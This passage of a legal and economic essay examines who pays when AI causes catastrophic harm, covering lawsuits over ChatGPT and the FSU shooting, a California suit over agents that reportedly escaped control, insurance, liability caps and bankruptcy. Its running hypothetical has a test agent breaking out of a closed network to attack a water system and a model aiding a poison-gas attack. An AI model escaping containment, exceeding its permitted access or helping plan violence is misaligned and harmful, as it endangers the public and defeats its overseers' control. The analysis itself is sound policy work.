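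The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state must adopt national laws to implement it. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate individuals for death, injury and damage to private property, even if the manufacturer took care. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the judge can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

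For a model released after that date, the station killer's crime would not by itself reduce what Larkfield owed, because the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim even when a third party's act contributed to the damage. The families would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective. Larkfield would probably not be liable under the directive for the water attack, because the directive exempts a manufacturer that neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

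The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume causation in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans harmed by an escaped test agent therefore depend on national rules about fault.

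### The cases now in court

The lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise many of the same questions as the station attack, on a much smaller scale. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. Her claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). She alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it told him how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest.

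Joshi's complaint focuses on ChatGPT's design as well as on what it told Ikner. The complaint argues that his conversations, taken together, would have alerted any thinking human, and that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat (EIN Presswire, *Lawsuit*, 2026). A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

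OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company asked the court in September to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

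The claimants then amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too. The court had apparently not ruled by 4 December 2026. If OpenAI wins because the questions were too ordinary to reveal a plan, the station victims could argue that weeks of questions about poison gas are far more alarming than a question about busy times on campus.

A California case resembles the water attack, though nobody died. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times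 during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Bonta is suing under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public, and under the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. A state can bring such a case over a continuing danger, without waiting for deaths. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

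Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Private lawsuits may therefore reveal little about accidents in which the victim and the developer do business together.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

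The common law also has a form of strict liability for certain dangerous activities, which began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In 1860, water from a new reservoir that John Rylands had commissioned for his Lancashire mill burst through disused shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had hired competent people and had not known about the shafts, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule from that case, someone who makes an unusual use of land by keeping something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does.

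Bereaved families in England could not use the rule in Rylands v Fletcher to sue over deaths caused by an AI agent that broke out of a closed network, even though its escape closely resembles that of the reservoir water in that case. The House of Lords ruled in 2003 that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover death or personal injury.

American courts have developed the idea further. Many of them follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

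1. a high degree of risk to people or property;
2. the likelihood that any harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. how uncommon the activity is;
5. how unsuitable the place is for it;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge weighs the factors together, and the result depends heavily on how the judge describes the activity. "Developing AI" has enormous value and mostly does no physical harm, while "running an autonomous hacking agent with its safeguards off" is rare and plainly dangerous. The water victims would want the narrower description because the first, second and fourth factors would then favour them. Where the activity takes place matters less for software, though a network with any route to the internet could count as unsuitable.

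The third factor weakens the argument for strict liability if Larkfield could have prevented the escape by disconnecting a cable. Reasonable care would then have eliminated the risk, and the proper claim would be negligence. The argument is stronger if nobody yet knows how to contain such an agent reliably.

For the station attack, the relevant activity is offering the public a general-purpose model that millions of people find useful. Courts also tend to refuse to impose strict liability for a dangerous object once it has left the defendant's control. This objection is weaker if the model runs on Larkfield's own servers, where the company can monitor and block each answer, than if the company has published the model's weights.

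Courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A legislature could impose it by statute.

### Two opposite bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill to hold AI companies accountable for catastrophic harm. In February, Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced an opposing proposal in Illinois, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. The terms of the model bill come from the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), and those of SB 3444 from the Illinois General Assembly's text.

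| | Model strict liability bill | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct |
| **Developer's liability** | Strict, with no need to prove a defect | None, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly or failed to publish the required documents |
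| **Published weights** | Liability for foreseeable harm for five years after release | No special rule |
| **Businesses using the model** | Exempt; contracts cannot make them cover the developer's liability | No special rule |
| **Existing claims** | Remain available | Blocked where the shield applies |

Under the model bill, Larkfield would be liable for the water attack however carefully it had run the test. It could not defend itself by arguing that the agent "acted on its own". The station victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they would still have to prove that Lark-3 caused their losses, so Larkfield could keep arguing that the killer did not need Lark-3's help.

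The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, which cannot test or repair the model. In theory, strict liability also makes companies consider more of the risk. A company that pays for every accident has reason to consider everything that affects the risk, including whether to release the model, whereas a negligence rule rewards only the precautions that a court can check.

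The main objection to making developers pay for all the catastrophic harm their models cause is that developers do not capture all the benefits. They may therefore withhold products that would do more good than damage. But blasting is also useful, and construction continues even though the law makes blasters pay for the harm they cause.

SB 3444 would protect Larkfield in the station attack, even if it had been careless, as long as it had published and followed a safety protocol and had published a report on its tests when it released Lark-3. It would not need to publish new documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's AI safety requirements or agreeing to let a US federal agency test its models.

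The bill is less clear about the water attack. Its definition of harm covers autonomous criminal conduct, but the report is due when a model is released, and this one had not been. Larkfield might therefore have to rely on one of the alternative routes.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The bill would also make the cost of an accident more predictable and reward companies for publishing their safety work. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

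The threshold would also have the strange result that a careless developer could owe damages to every victim of an attack with 90 casualties but nothing to the victims of one with 120.

SB 3444 stalled in committee after three deadline extensions. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires developers to publish safety information but doesn't give them the immunity SB 3444 proposed. That weakens the case for offering immunity in return for disclosure, at least in Illinois.

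### Can the company be a criminal?

A company acts through people, so prosecutors usually have to find someone whose act and state of mind count as the company's own. In the United States, that can be any employee who commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law is narrower. Traditionally, only the few people who directed the company counted, but legislation has added senior managers acting within their authority.

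Britain also has an offence of corporate manslaughter, of which an organisation can be convicted even if no individual is guilty. It applies when the way an organisation runs its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's failings are a substantial part of that breach.

A prosecutor in the station case would probably find no Larkfield employee who wanted to help the killer, and carelessness does not make someone an accomplice to murder. Manslaughter is more plausible if managers knew that Lark-3 was helping people make weapons and left it running, since PG&E's guilty pleas show that an American company can be guilty of manslaughter without intending to kill anyone. The prosecutor would still have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt.

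Although the water attack resembles a computer crime, it is hard to identify an offender. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when a person intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has similar requirements. Larkfield's engineers intended to run a test and did not know that the agent would enter the water system, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. The legal position would change if an engineer saw the agent inside the system and let it continue.

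Mihailis Diamantis, an American legal scholar, has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it, much as if the system were an employee. Slabe, a researcher on AI liability and former lawyer, objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards. Proving a guilty mind could also be difficult and expensive, because a court would have to infer it from patterns in the system's behaviour.

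He suggests a new offence modelled on a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if it fails to prevent certain frauds committed for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. For AI, prosecutors would have to show that a company had developed and deployed a system, even if only for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

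This would solve the main problem in the water case, because the prosecution would not have to prove that an engineer or an agent intended the break-in. The trial would be about Larkfield's containment measures, and Larkfield, which has the evidence, would have to justify them. The station attack could qualify too if the prosecution proved that Lark-3 had contributed materially to the deaths.

Slabe rejects criminal liability without any such defence because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the moral force of convictions. But the defence he favours has the same weakness as negligence law. Until the industry has settled safety practices, a company cannot be sure which precautions a court will consider reasonable, and that uncertainty is harder to justify when the result is a criminal record.

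Florida is testing how far existing criminal law applies to AI developers. In April 2026 its prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he opened fire between 11:30 and 13:30, the hours ChatGPT had listed as the student union's busiest. Prosecutors later extended the inquiry to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the suspect had asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body.

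Attorney General James Uthmeier says his office is examining how much executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and how closely they were involved, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He needs that evidence because ChatGPT has no guilty mind that the law could attribute to OpenAI.

In September Uthmeier also called for a law that would punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, with fines, payments to victims, court-appointed monitors and possibly suspension of their business in Florida. Legislators cannot consider it before their next regular session in March 2027 unless there is a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. As of 4 December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI with any crime.

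## What if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns?

Victims who win in court will get little if the developer can't pay. The railway at Lac-Mégantic had insurance for only about 3% of the claims against it. Frontier developers are far richer than a small railway, but the damage could also be far greater. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares it to Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

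A company is judgment-proof if it lacks the money to pay all the damages a court would award. Its victims go partly unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent accidents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how being unable to pay changes a company's decisions.

### Why a company would refuse a worthwhile precaution

In Shavell's model, a company held strictly liable chooses the level of precaution that minimises this sum:

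x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is the cost of the precaution, p(x) is the probability of an accident once the company has taken it, y is what the company owns and h is the harm. After an accident the company pays min(y, h), the smaller of the two, because it cannot pay more than it owns. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h, which counts the whole harm.

Suppose Larkfield AI owns $50 billion, and an accident with its models could do $1 trillion of damage. The chance of such an accident is 1% a year, and Larkfield could cut it to 0.5% by spending $1 billion a year.

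The precaution costs $1 billion and would reduce the expected harm to society from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. But Larkfield can never lose more than $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from $500 million to $250 million. Larkfield declines because it would spend $1 billion to save $250 million.

The problem is milder under negligence law, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If a court would accept this precaution as proper care, taking it would remove all of Larkfield's expected liability instead of half.

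| What the company owns | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

A company would therefore need $100 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself under negligence, and $200 billion under strict liability, so Larkfield refuses it under either rule.

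A judgment-proof company may also take up activities it should leave alone. Suppose the model earns Larkfield $2 billion a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Larkfield runs the model anyway, because it expects to pay only $500 million.

People disagree about how many real developers resemble Larkfield. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks a $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but could easily bankrupt many start-ups. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.) By the arithmetic above, a company with $300 billion would buy the precaution although it could not pay even a third of the $1 trillion.

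His figures for the start-ups are from mid-2025 and already out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $852 billion a year later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Owners who stood to lose $852 billion in an accident would save about $4.3 billion a year by taking the precaution. But victims could not collect nearly that much and might not be properly compensated, because most of OpenAI's value consists of hoped-for profits, which the accident might destroy.

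Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason developers neglect catastrophic risks. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on competition for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research that one company pays for. If he is right, ensuring that developers can pay for the damage would solve only part of the problem.

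### Compulsory insurance

Larkfield has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost at least as much as the expected harm, $10 billion a year, and would mostly pay for losses that Larkfield would otherwise leave to its victims.

A law could require Larkfield to buy the insurance cover anyway. Suppose the insurer charged exactly the expected loss and could check whether Larkfield had taken the precaution. Taking it would then cut the premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, so Larkfield would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion.

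If the insurer cannot see what Larkfield does, the precaution does not lower the premium, so it saves Larkfield nothing. Compulsory cover can make matters worse. Suppose a different precaution had the same effect but cost $200 million. An uninsured Larkfield would take it because it would save $250 million, but a fully insured Larkfield would not.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore compares insurance with a rule that only companies with enough assets may engage in the activity. With these numbers, a minimum of $200 billion would admit only companies willing to buy the precaution. But it would also exclude Larkfield, even if its model did far more good than harm.

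The insurance market could not supply $1 trillion of cover. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it. With $20 billion of cover, Larkfield and its insurer would together have $70 billion at stake. The precaution would then save $350 million a year, still much less than it costs.

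There is some evidence from other industries that insurance requirements work. Trout's review cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less.

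How well insurance prevents harm seems to depend on the type of accident. According to Trout, it tends to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution the benefit is weak at best, and insured firms have sometimes taken less care. These results are only weak evidence about AI. Tanks and oil wells have long accident records, and inspectors know what to look for, but insurers have no comparable record for frontier models.

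Trout considers whether insurers can price a disaster that has never happened. He argues that they have coped fairly well with rare dangers once they knew to consider them. American nuclear insurers, for example, employ engineers to inspect power stations and adjust premiums according to the results. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not foreseen, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which affordable terrorism cover became scarce.

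He expects insurers to refuse cover for AI catastrophes, fill it with exclusions or charge an annual premium of more than 10% of the maximum payout. On $20 billion of cover, that would be over $2 billion, ten times Larkfield's expected claims. Such a premium would discourage risky projects, but it would encourage precautions only if the insurer lowered it for companies that took them.

Current insurance policies offer little protection against mass harm. Trout says they probably cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots, though few mention AI explicitly. They almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion could easily apply to the attack on the water system.

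Insurers also began to exclude AI itself. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. They are optional, so their publication does not show how many policies now contain them. An insurer that used the broadest wording could refuse to pay for the deaths in the railway station as well.

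Trout warns against a mandate that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers add exclusions. That much cover would make the precaution worth only $500,000 more a year to Larkfield. He prefers a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, with cover from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. This mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

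### A limit on liability, as for nuclear power

American nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now requires the operator of a large nuclear power station to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

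Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate any remaining victims. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million, all from private insurance, and no accident has yet drawn on the other reactors' contributions.

Applying these sums unchanged to Larkfield would barely affect its decision. If it had to cover only $500 million of insurance and $158 million for the common fund, the precaution would save it about $3 million a year. A nuclear operator has other reasons to be careful, including strict inspections and the risk of losing an expensive reactor.

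In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a version with a far higher limit. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and only they would be liable, not their suppliers or business customers. He suggests that raising the limit much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

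If Larkfield could insure itself for that $200 billion at a fair price, the precaution would lower its premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, saving just enough to pay for the precaution. But Trout later estimated that the market can provide a tenth of that cover, so most of it would have to come from a common fund or the state.

Critics could fairly call the limit a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear the $800 billion above it, an expected loss of $8 billion a year. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Larkfield's victims now bear everything above $50 billion, an expected $9.5 billion a year, so a $200 billion limit would leave them better off.

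That answer doesn't work for a company with $400 billion, because the precaution would cut its expected damages from $4 billion a year to $2 billion. A low limit on liability would be a mistake even for Larkfield. If the law capped its liability at the $20 billion it could insure, the precaution would save it only $100 million a year, less than it does now.

If claims were limited to the developer, victims of a catastrophe could no longer sue a richer supplier, as Megan Garcia did with Google. But insurers would not have to set money aside for claims against several companies over the same accident, so they could offer the developer more cover.

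### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman, who wrote his proposal as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each would owe a share based on how risky its own business was, as measured by factors such as computing power and revenue from AI. He models the scheme on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

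Suppose Larkfield's rivals could pay $600 billion between them. The victims would receive $650 billion instead of $50 billion. Larkfield would still save only $250 million by taking the precaution, but its rivals would save $3 billion a year. The rivals would gain even if they paid the precaution's whole $1 billion cost, and they could make safety standards a condition of joining a shared insurance fund.

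That assumes the other developers know what Larkfield is doing. Developers guard their code and test results from one another, and companies that meet to discuss each other's plans may break competition law. Friedman suggests using outside auditors and writing an exemption from competition law into the statute.

Nuclear operators have managed something similar. As Trout recounts, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their power stations and shares good practice. When one operator ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But most electricity companies then served separate regions and had little to fear from sharing information. AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers, so peer inspection would probably be harder.

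Sharing the bill with rivals could also make a company less careful, since they would pay for part of the damage it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He accepts that keeping the company in business may sometimes be better, for instance if it was close to an important safety discovery. The rivals could then contribute earlier, perhaps through loans that the company had to repay.

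The scheme would be weakest in a disaster that frightened investors away from the whole industry. Larkfield's rivals might have owned $600 billion the day before, but much of that value could disappear along with Larkfield's.

### Making shareholders pay

Limited liability exists because legislators chose it. Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves against it by charging more or demanding security, but the people in the railway station had no chance to negotiate with Larkfield. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should therefore pay the damages that their company cannot.

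Under their proposal, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their shares. An investor with $10 million in Larkfield owns one five-thousandth of the company. If Larkfield caused $1 trillion of harm and paid its $50 billion, the investor would owe $190 million of the remaining $950 billion.

Courts could change Larkfield's decision without collecting the full amount. If shareholders could realistically pay $150 billion on top of the company's $50 billion, its owners would have $200 billion at stake, and the precaution would be worth its cost to them. Shareholders would also have good reason to ask about safety before investing.

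Wealthy investors might respond by selling their shares to people with little to lose, or by holding them through companies with no other assets. Foreign shareholders could be hard to pursue. To limit last-minute sales, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed placing liability on whoever owned the shares when managers first realised that large claims were likely. That rule would be less effective after an unforeseen accident, because investors might have moved their shares into such companies years before.

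Courts would also have to collect from thousands of small investors and pension funds, and the fear of personal ruin could keep people from financing useful companies. However, California made shareholders liable for a proportionate share of their companies' debts until 1931, and people still invested there. Those companies could not do $1 trillion of damage, so their history is weak evidence about the largest risks.

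### The state as last insurer

Governments often end up paying for disasters, as Japan did after Fukushima. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that each developer pay the state a fee before training a large model, and that the state in return cover losses that no private insurer could.

If the state covered the $950 billion that Larkfield could not pay and charged a fee equal to the expected loss, the fee would be $9.5 billion a year. The precaution would halve the fee, saving Larkfield $4.75 billion a year. Together with the $250 million that Larkfield already saves, its benefit would be $5 billion, equal to the benefit to society. If Larkfield's model did not earn enough to pay the fee, the company would have to stop running it.

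The difficulty is setting the fee. Under earlier versions of the nuclear programme, the government charged according to a reactor's maximum power. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running one more safely. A fee based only on the computing power used to train a model would have the same fault.

Trout would instead survey independent experts and the developers themselves about how likely particular disasters are. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly, provided most of the others do too. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee.

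Honest experts can still be wrong. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Fees based on such different opinions would vary widely. Trout replies that government inspectors would cost more and would struggle to learn what the companies know, and that courts would use even less of the available information.

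### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois's proposed liability shield, would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

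Suppose one of Larkfield's agents escapes about once a year and does $100 million of damage before anyone stops it. Each escape has a 1% chance of becoming the $1 trillion catastrophe. After each near miss, a court would add $9.5 billion in punitive damages, which is 1% of the $950 billion that Larkfield could not have paid. If the precaution halves the number of escapes, Larkfield saves $4.75 billion a year in punitive damages as well as its original $250 million, so it again has the same reason to act as society does.

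No court can know that the chance was 1%. Trout expects judges and juries to produce erratic estimates, and thinks companies might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. But a court could underestimate the danger by a factor of six and still persuade Larkfield to take the precaution, because Larkfield would do so if it expected to pay more than $1.5 billion per near miss. Overestimates, however, could drive useful models off the market.

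The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said punitive damages will rarely be lawful if they are ten or more times the compensation. The award against Larkfield would be 95 times the damage. Trout also thinks the proposal might violate due process and would require a major change in American law. A statute setting out the calculation would at least give companies warning, but courts would still have to decide whether such large awards were constitutional.

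Weil's scheme also depends on someone suing. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion, so a court would have had no private case in which to award punitive damages.

A company might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one. Weil accepted this point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He argues that courts should award the highest damages where preventing the smaller harm would also have done the most to prevent the catastrophe.

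The proposal works less well if near misses are rare. Suppose Larkfield has one only every fifty years. The court would have to award $475 billion to reflect the same danger, but Larkfield could pay only $50 billion. The precaution would save Larkfield $750 million a year in total, so it would again decline to take it. Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well where developers expect few such warnings, and that liability would then probably not deter them enough.

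### When nobody is left to sue

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, or destroy so much that no court could function. No legal remedy could then compensate anyone. A developer that wants to survive already has a reason to avoid such a disaster, and the threat of a lawsuit would not add to it, even if the law also made rivals or shareholders liable. Insurers would have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since they would never receive a claim. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction.

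A state fee and damages for near misses could still influence a developer, because the developer would have to pay both while courts and governments existed. The fee would then be a tax on dangerous activity, since the insurance it paid for would be worthless. Both measures would work only if someone recognised the danger in time.

A rule requiring Larkfield to take the $1 billion precaution before running the model would work no matter how little the company owned. Shavell pointed out that such a rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of which precautions to require. The rule also would not make the company weigh the remaining risk when deciding whether to run the model at all.

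Van der Merwe and colleagues see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants liability to play the leading role. His position is hard to defend for the worst disasters because, as he concedes, they might come without a smaller one first as a warning.

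## How are victims paid when the company is insolvent?

If victims of the station attack sued Larkfield AI one by one, the first families to win might collect in full and leave nothing for the rest. Bankruptcy instead divides whatever the company owns in a single proceeding. In the United States, a large company facing mass claims usually files under Chapter 11.

### From the filing to the vote

The filing puts almost everything Larkfield owns into an "estate" for its creditors, who include the victims. The existing managers normally stay in charge. Lawsuits and debt collection against the company stop immediately under what lawyers call the automatic stay. Customers may notice little change. Character Technologies said its chatbots were still running after it filed, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

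The stay does not block criminal prosecutions, or agencies and attorneys general enforcing safety law. A regulator could suspend Larkfield's licence the day after the filing. A state could still ask a court to keep Lark-3 offline or to set the amount of a civil penalty, but it would have to wait with the other creditors to collect that penalty.

An order is harder to distinguish from a debt when obeying it costs money. In 1985 the US Supreme Court treated one man's duty to clean up a waste site as an ordinary debt, because the state had already taken the site from him and only wanted him to pay. An order to switch off a model costs the developer revenue, but it doesn't require a payment to the state, so the bankruptcy stay should not prevent it.

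The court sets a deadline for claims, and anyone who misses it usually gets nothing. Holding a trial for every claim could take decades, so the judge can estimate what the uncertain ones are worth for the creditors' vote and the plan. A bankruptcy judge can't set the final value of a claim for death or injury, and those claimants keep any right they have to a jury. Most accept a sum from a fixed schedule instead, because a trial would take years and the fund might pay only a fraction of the award.

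The plan sets out what each class of creditors will receive. A class accepts the plan if more than half of its voting creditors approve it and those approving hold at least two-thirds of the value of the claims voted. The judge can impose the plan on a class that refuses, but every objector must receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation. Once the judge confirms the plan, it binds all creditors, including those who voted against it.

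### Nine cents on the dollar

Suppose Larkfield has borrowed heavily to build data centres and its assets would now fetch $60 billion. It owes $40 billion to secured lenders, who have first claim on particular assets such as the buildings and chips. It owes another $20 billion under contracts with suppliers and others who have no such claim. The victims' claims come to $200 billion.

The lenders take their $40 billion first, provided the assets pledged to them are worth that much. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, then some wages and taxes, but this example ignores these, which leaves $20 billion. Bereaved families rank equally with other unsecured creditors, such as the firm that cleaned Larkfield's offices. Together they are owed $220 billion, so each of these creditors receives about 9 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. A family with a $5 million claim gets about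 $455,000.

Because the lenders receive a fixed amount, a modest fall in the value of the business greatly reduces what the victims receive. If a regulator kept Lark-3 offline and the assets then sold for $45 billion, $5 billion would be left for the unsecured creditors. That 25% fall in value would cut their payout by 75%, to about 2 cents on the dollar. The victims of an attack may therefore have a financial interest in keeping the model behind it on the market, which is a good reason not to let creditors decide whether it is safe.

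A legislature could change the order of payment:

| Order of payment | Lenders | Victims | Contract creditors | Victims' payout per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders first, then everyone else equally | $40 billion | $18.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 9 cents |
| Lenders, then victims, then contracts | $40 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | 10 cents |
| All three equally | $9.2 billion | $46.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 23 cents |
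| Victims first | Nothing | $60 billion | Nothing | 30 cents |

Paying victims before suppliers, but not before lenders, would hardly increase the victims' payout. Paying victims before lenders would more than triple it, though they would still lose 70% of what Larkfield owed them.

The usual objection is that borrowing would become more expensive. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year and the lenders would lose their whole $40 billion in one, they would need about $400 million more in interest each year, an extra percentage point. Careful developers would pay it too if lenders couldn't tell them from careless ones, and some useful data centres would go unbuilt. But the risk already exists, and today it falls on strangers who, unlike the lenders, never agreed to deal with Larkfield.

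American maritime law already ranks people with valid injury claims against a ship ahead of a bank with a mortgage on it, and banks still finance ships. But shipowners can usually insure against such claims, whereas no insurer could cover $200 billion for Larkfield. A developer could also escape the rule by renting its chips, because chips owned by a cloud company are not part of the developer's estate.

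### The Johns-Manville trust

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. When Johns-Manville, a leading American maker of asbestos products, filed for Chapter 11 in 1982, it faced about 16,500 lawsuits, and many of its future victims did not yet know that they would fall ill. The judge appointed a lawyer to represent these future victims.

The plan, which took effect in 1988, set up a trust for asbestos victims and gave it cash, insurance money and a right to most of the reorganised company's shares. Anyone with an asbestos claim against Johns-Manville had to seek payment from the trust, and the company went back to business. At first the trust paid claims in full, but far more people applied than expected, and it ran short of cash within about two years. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5%.

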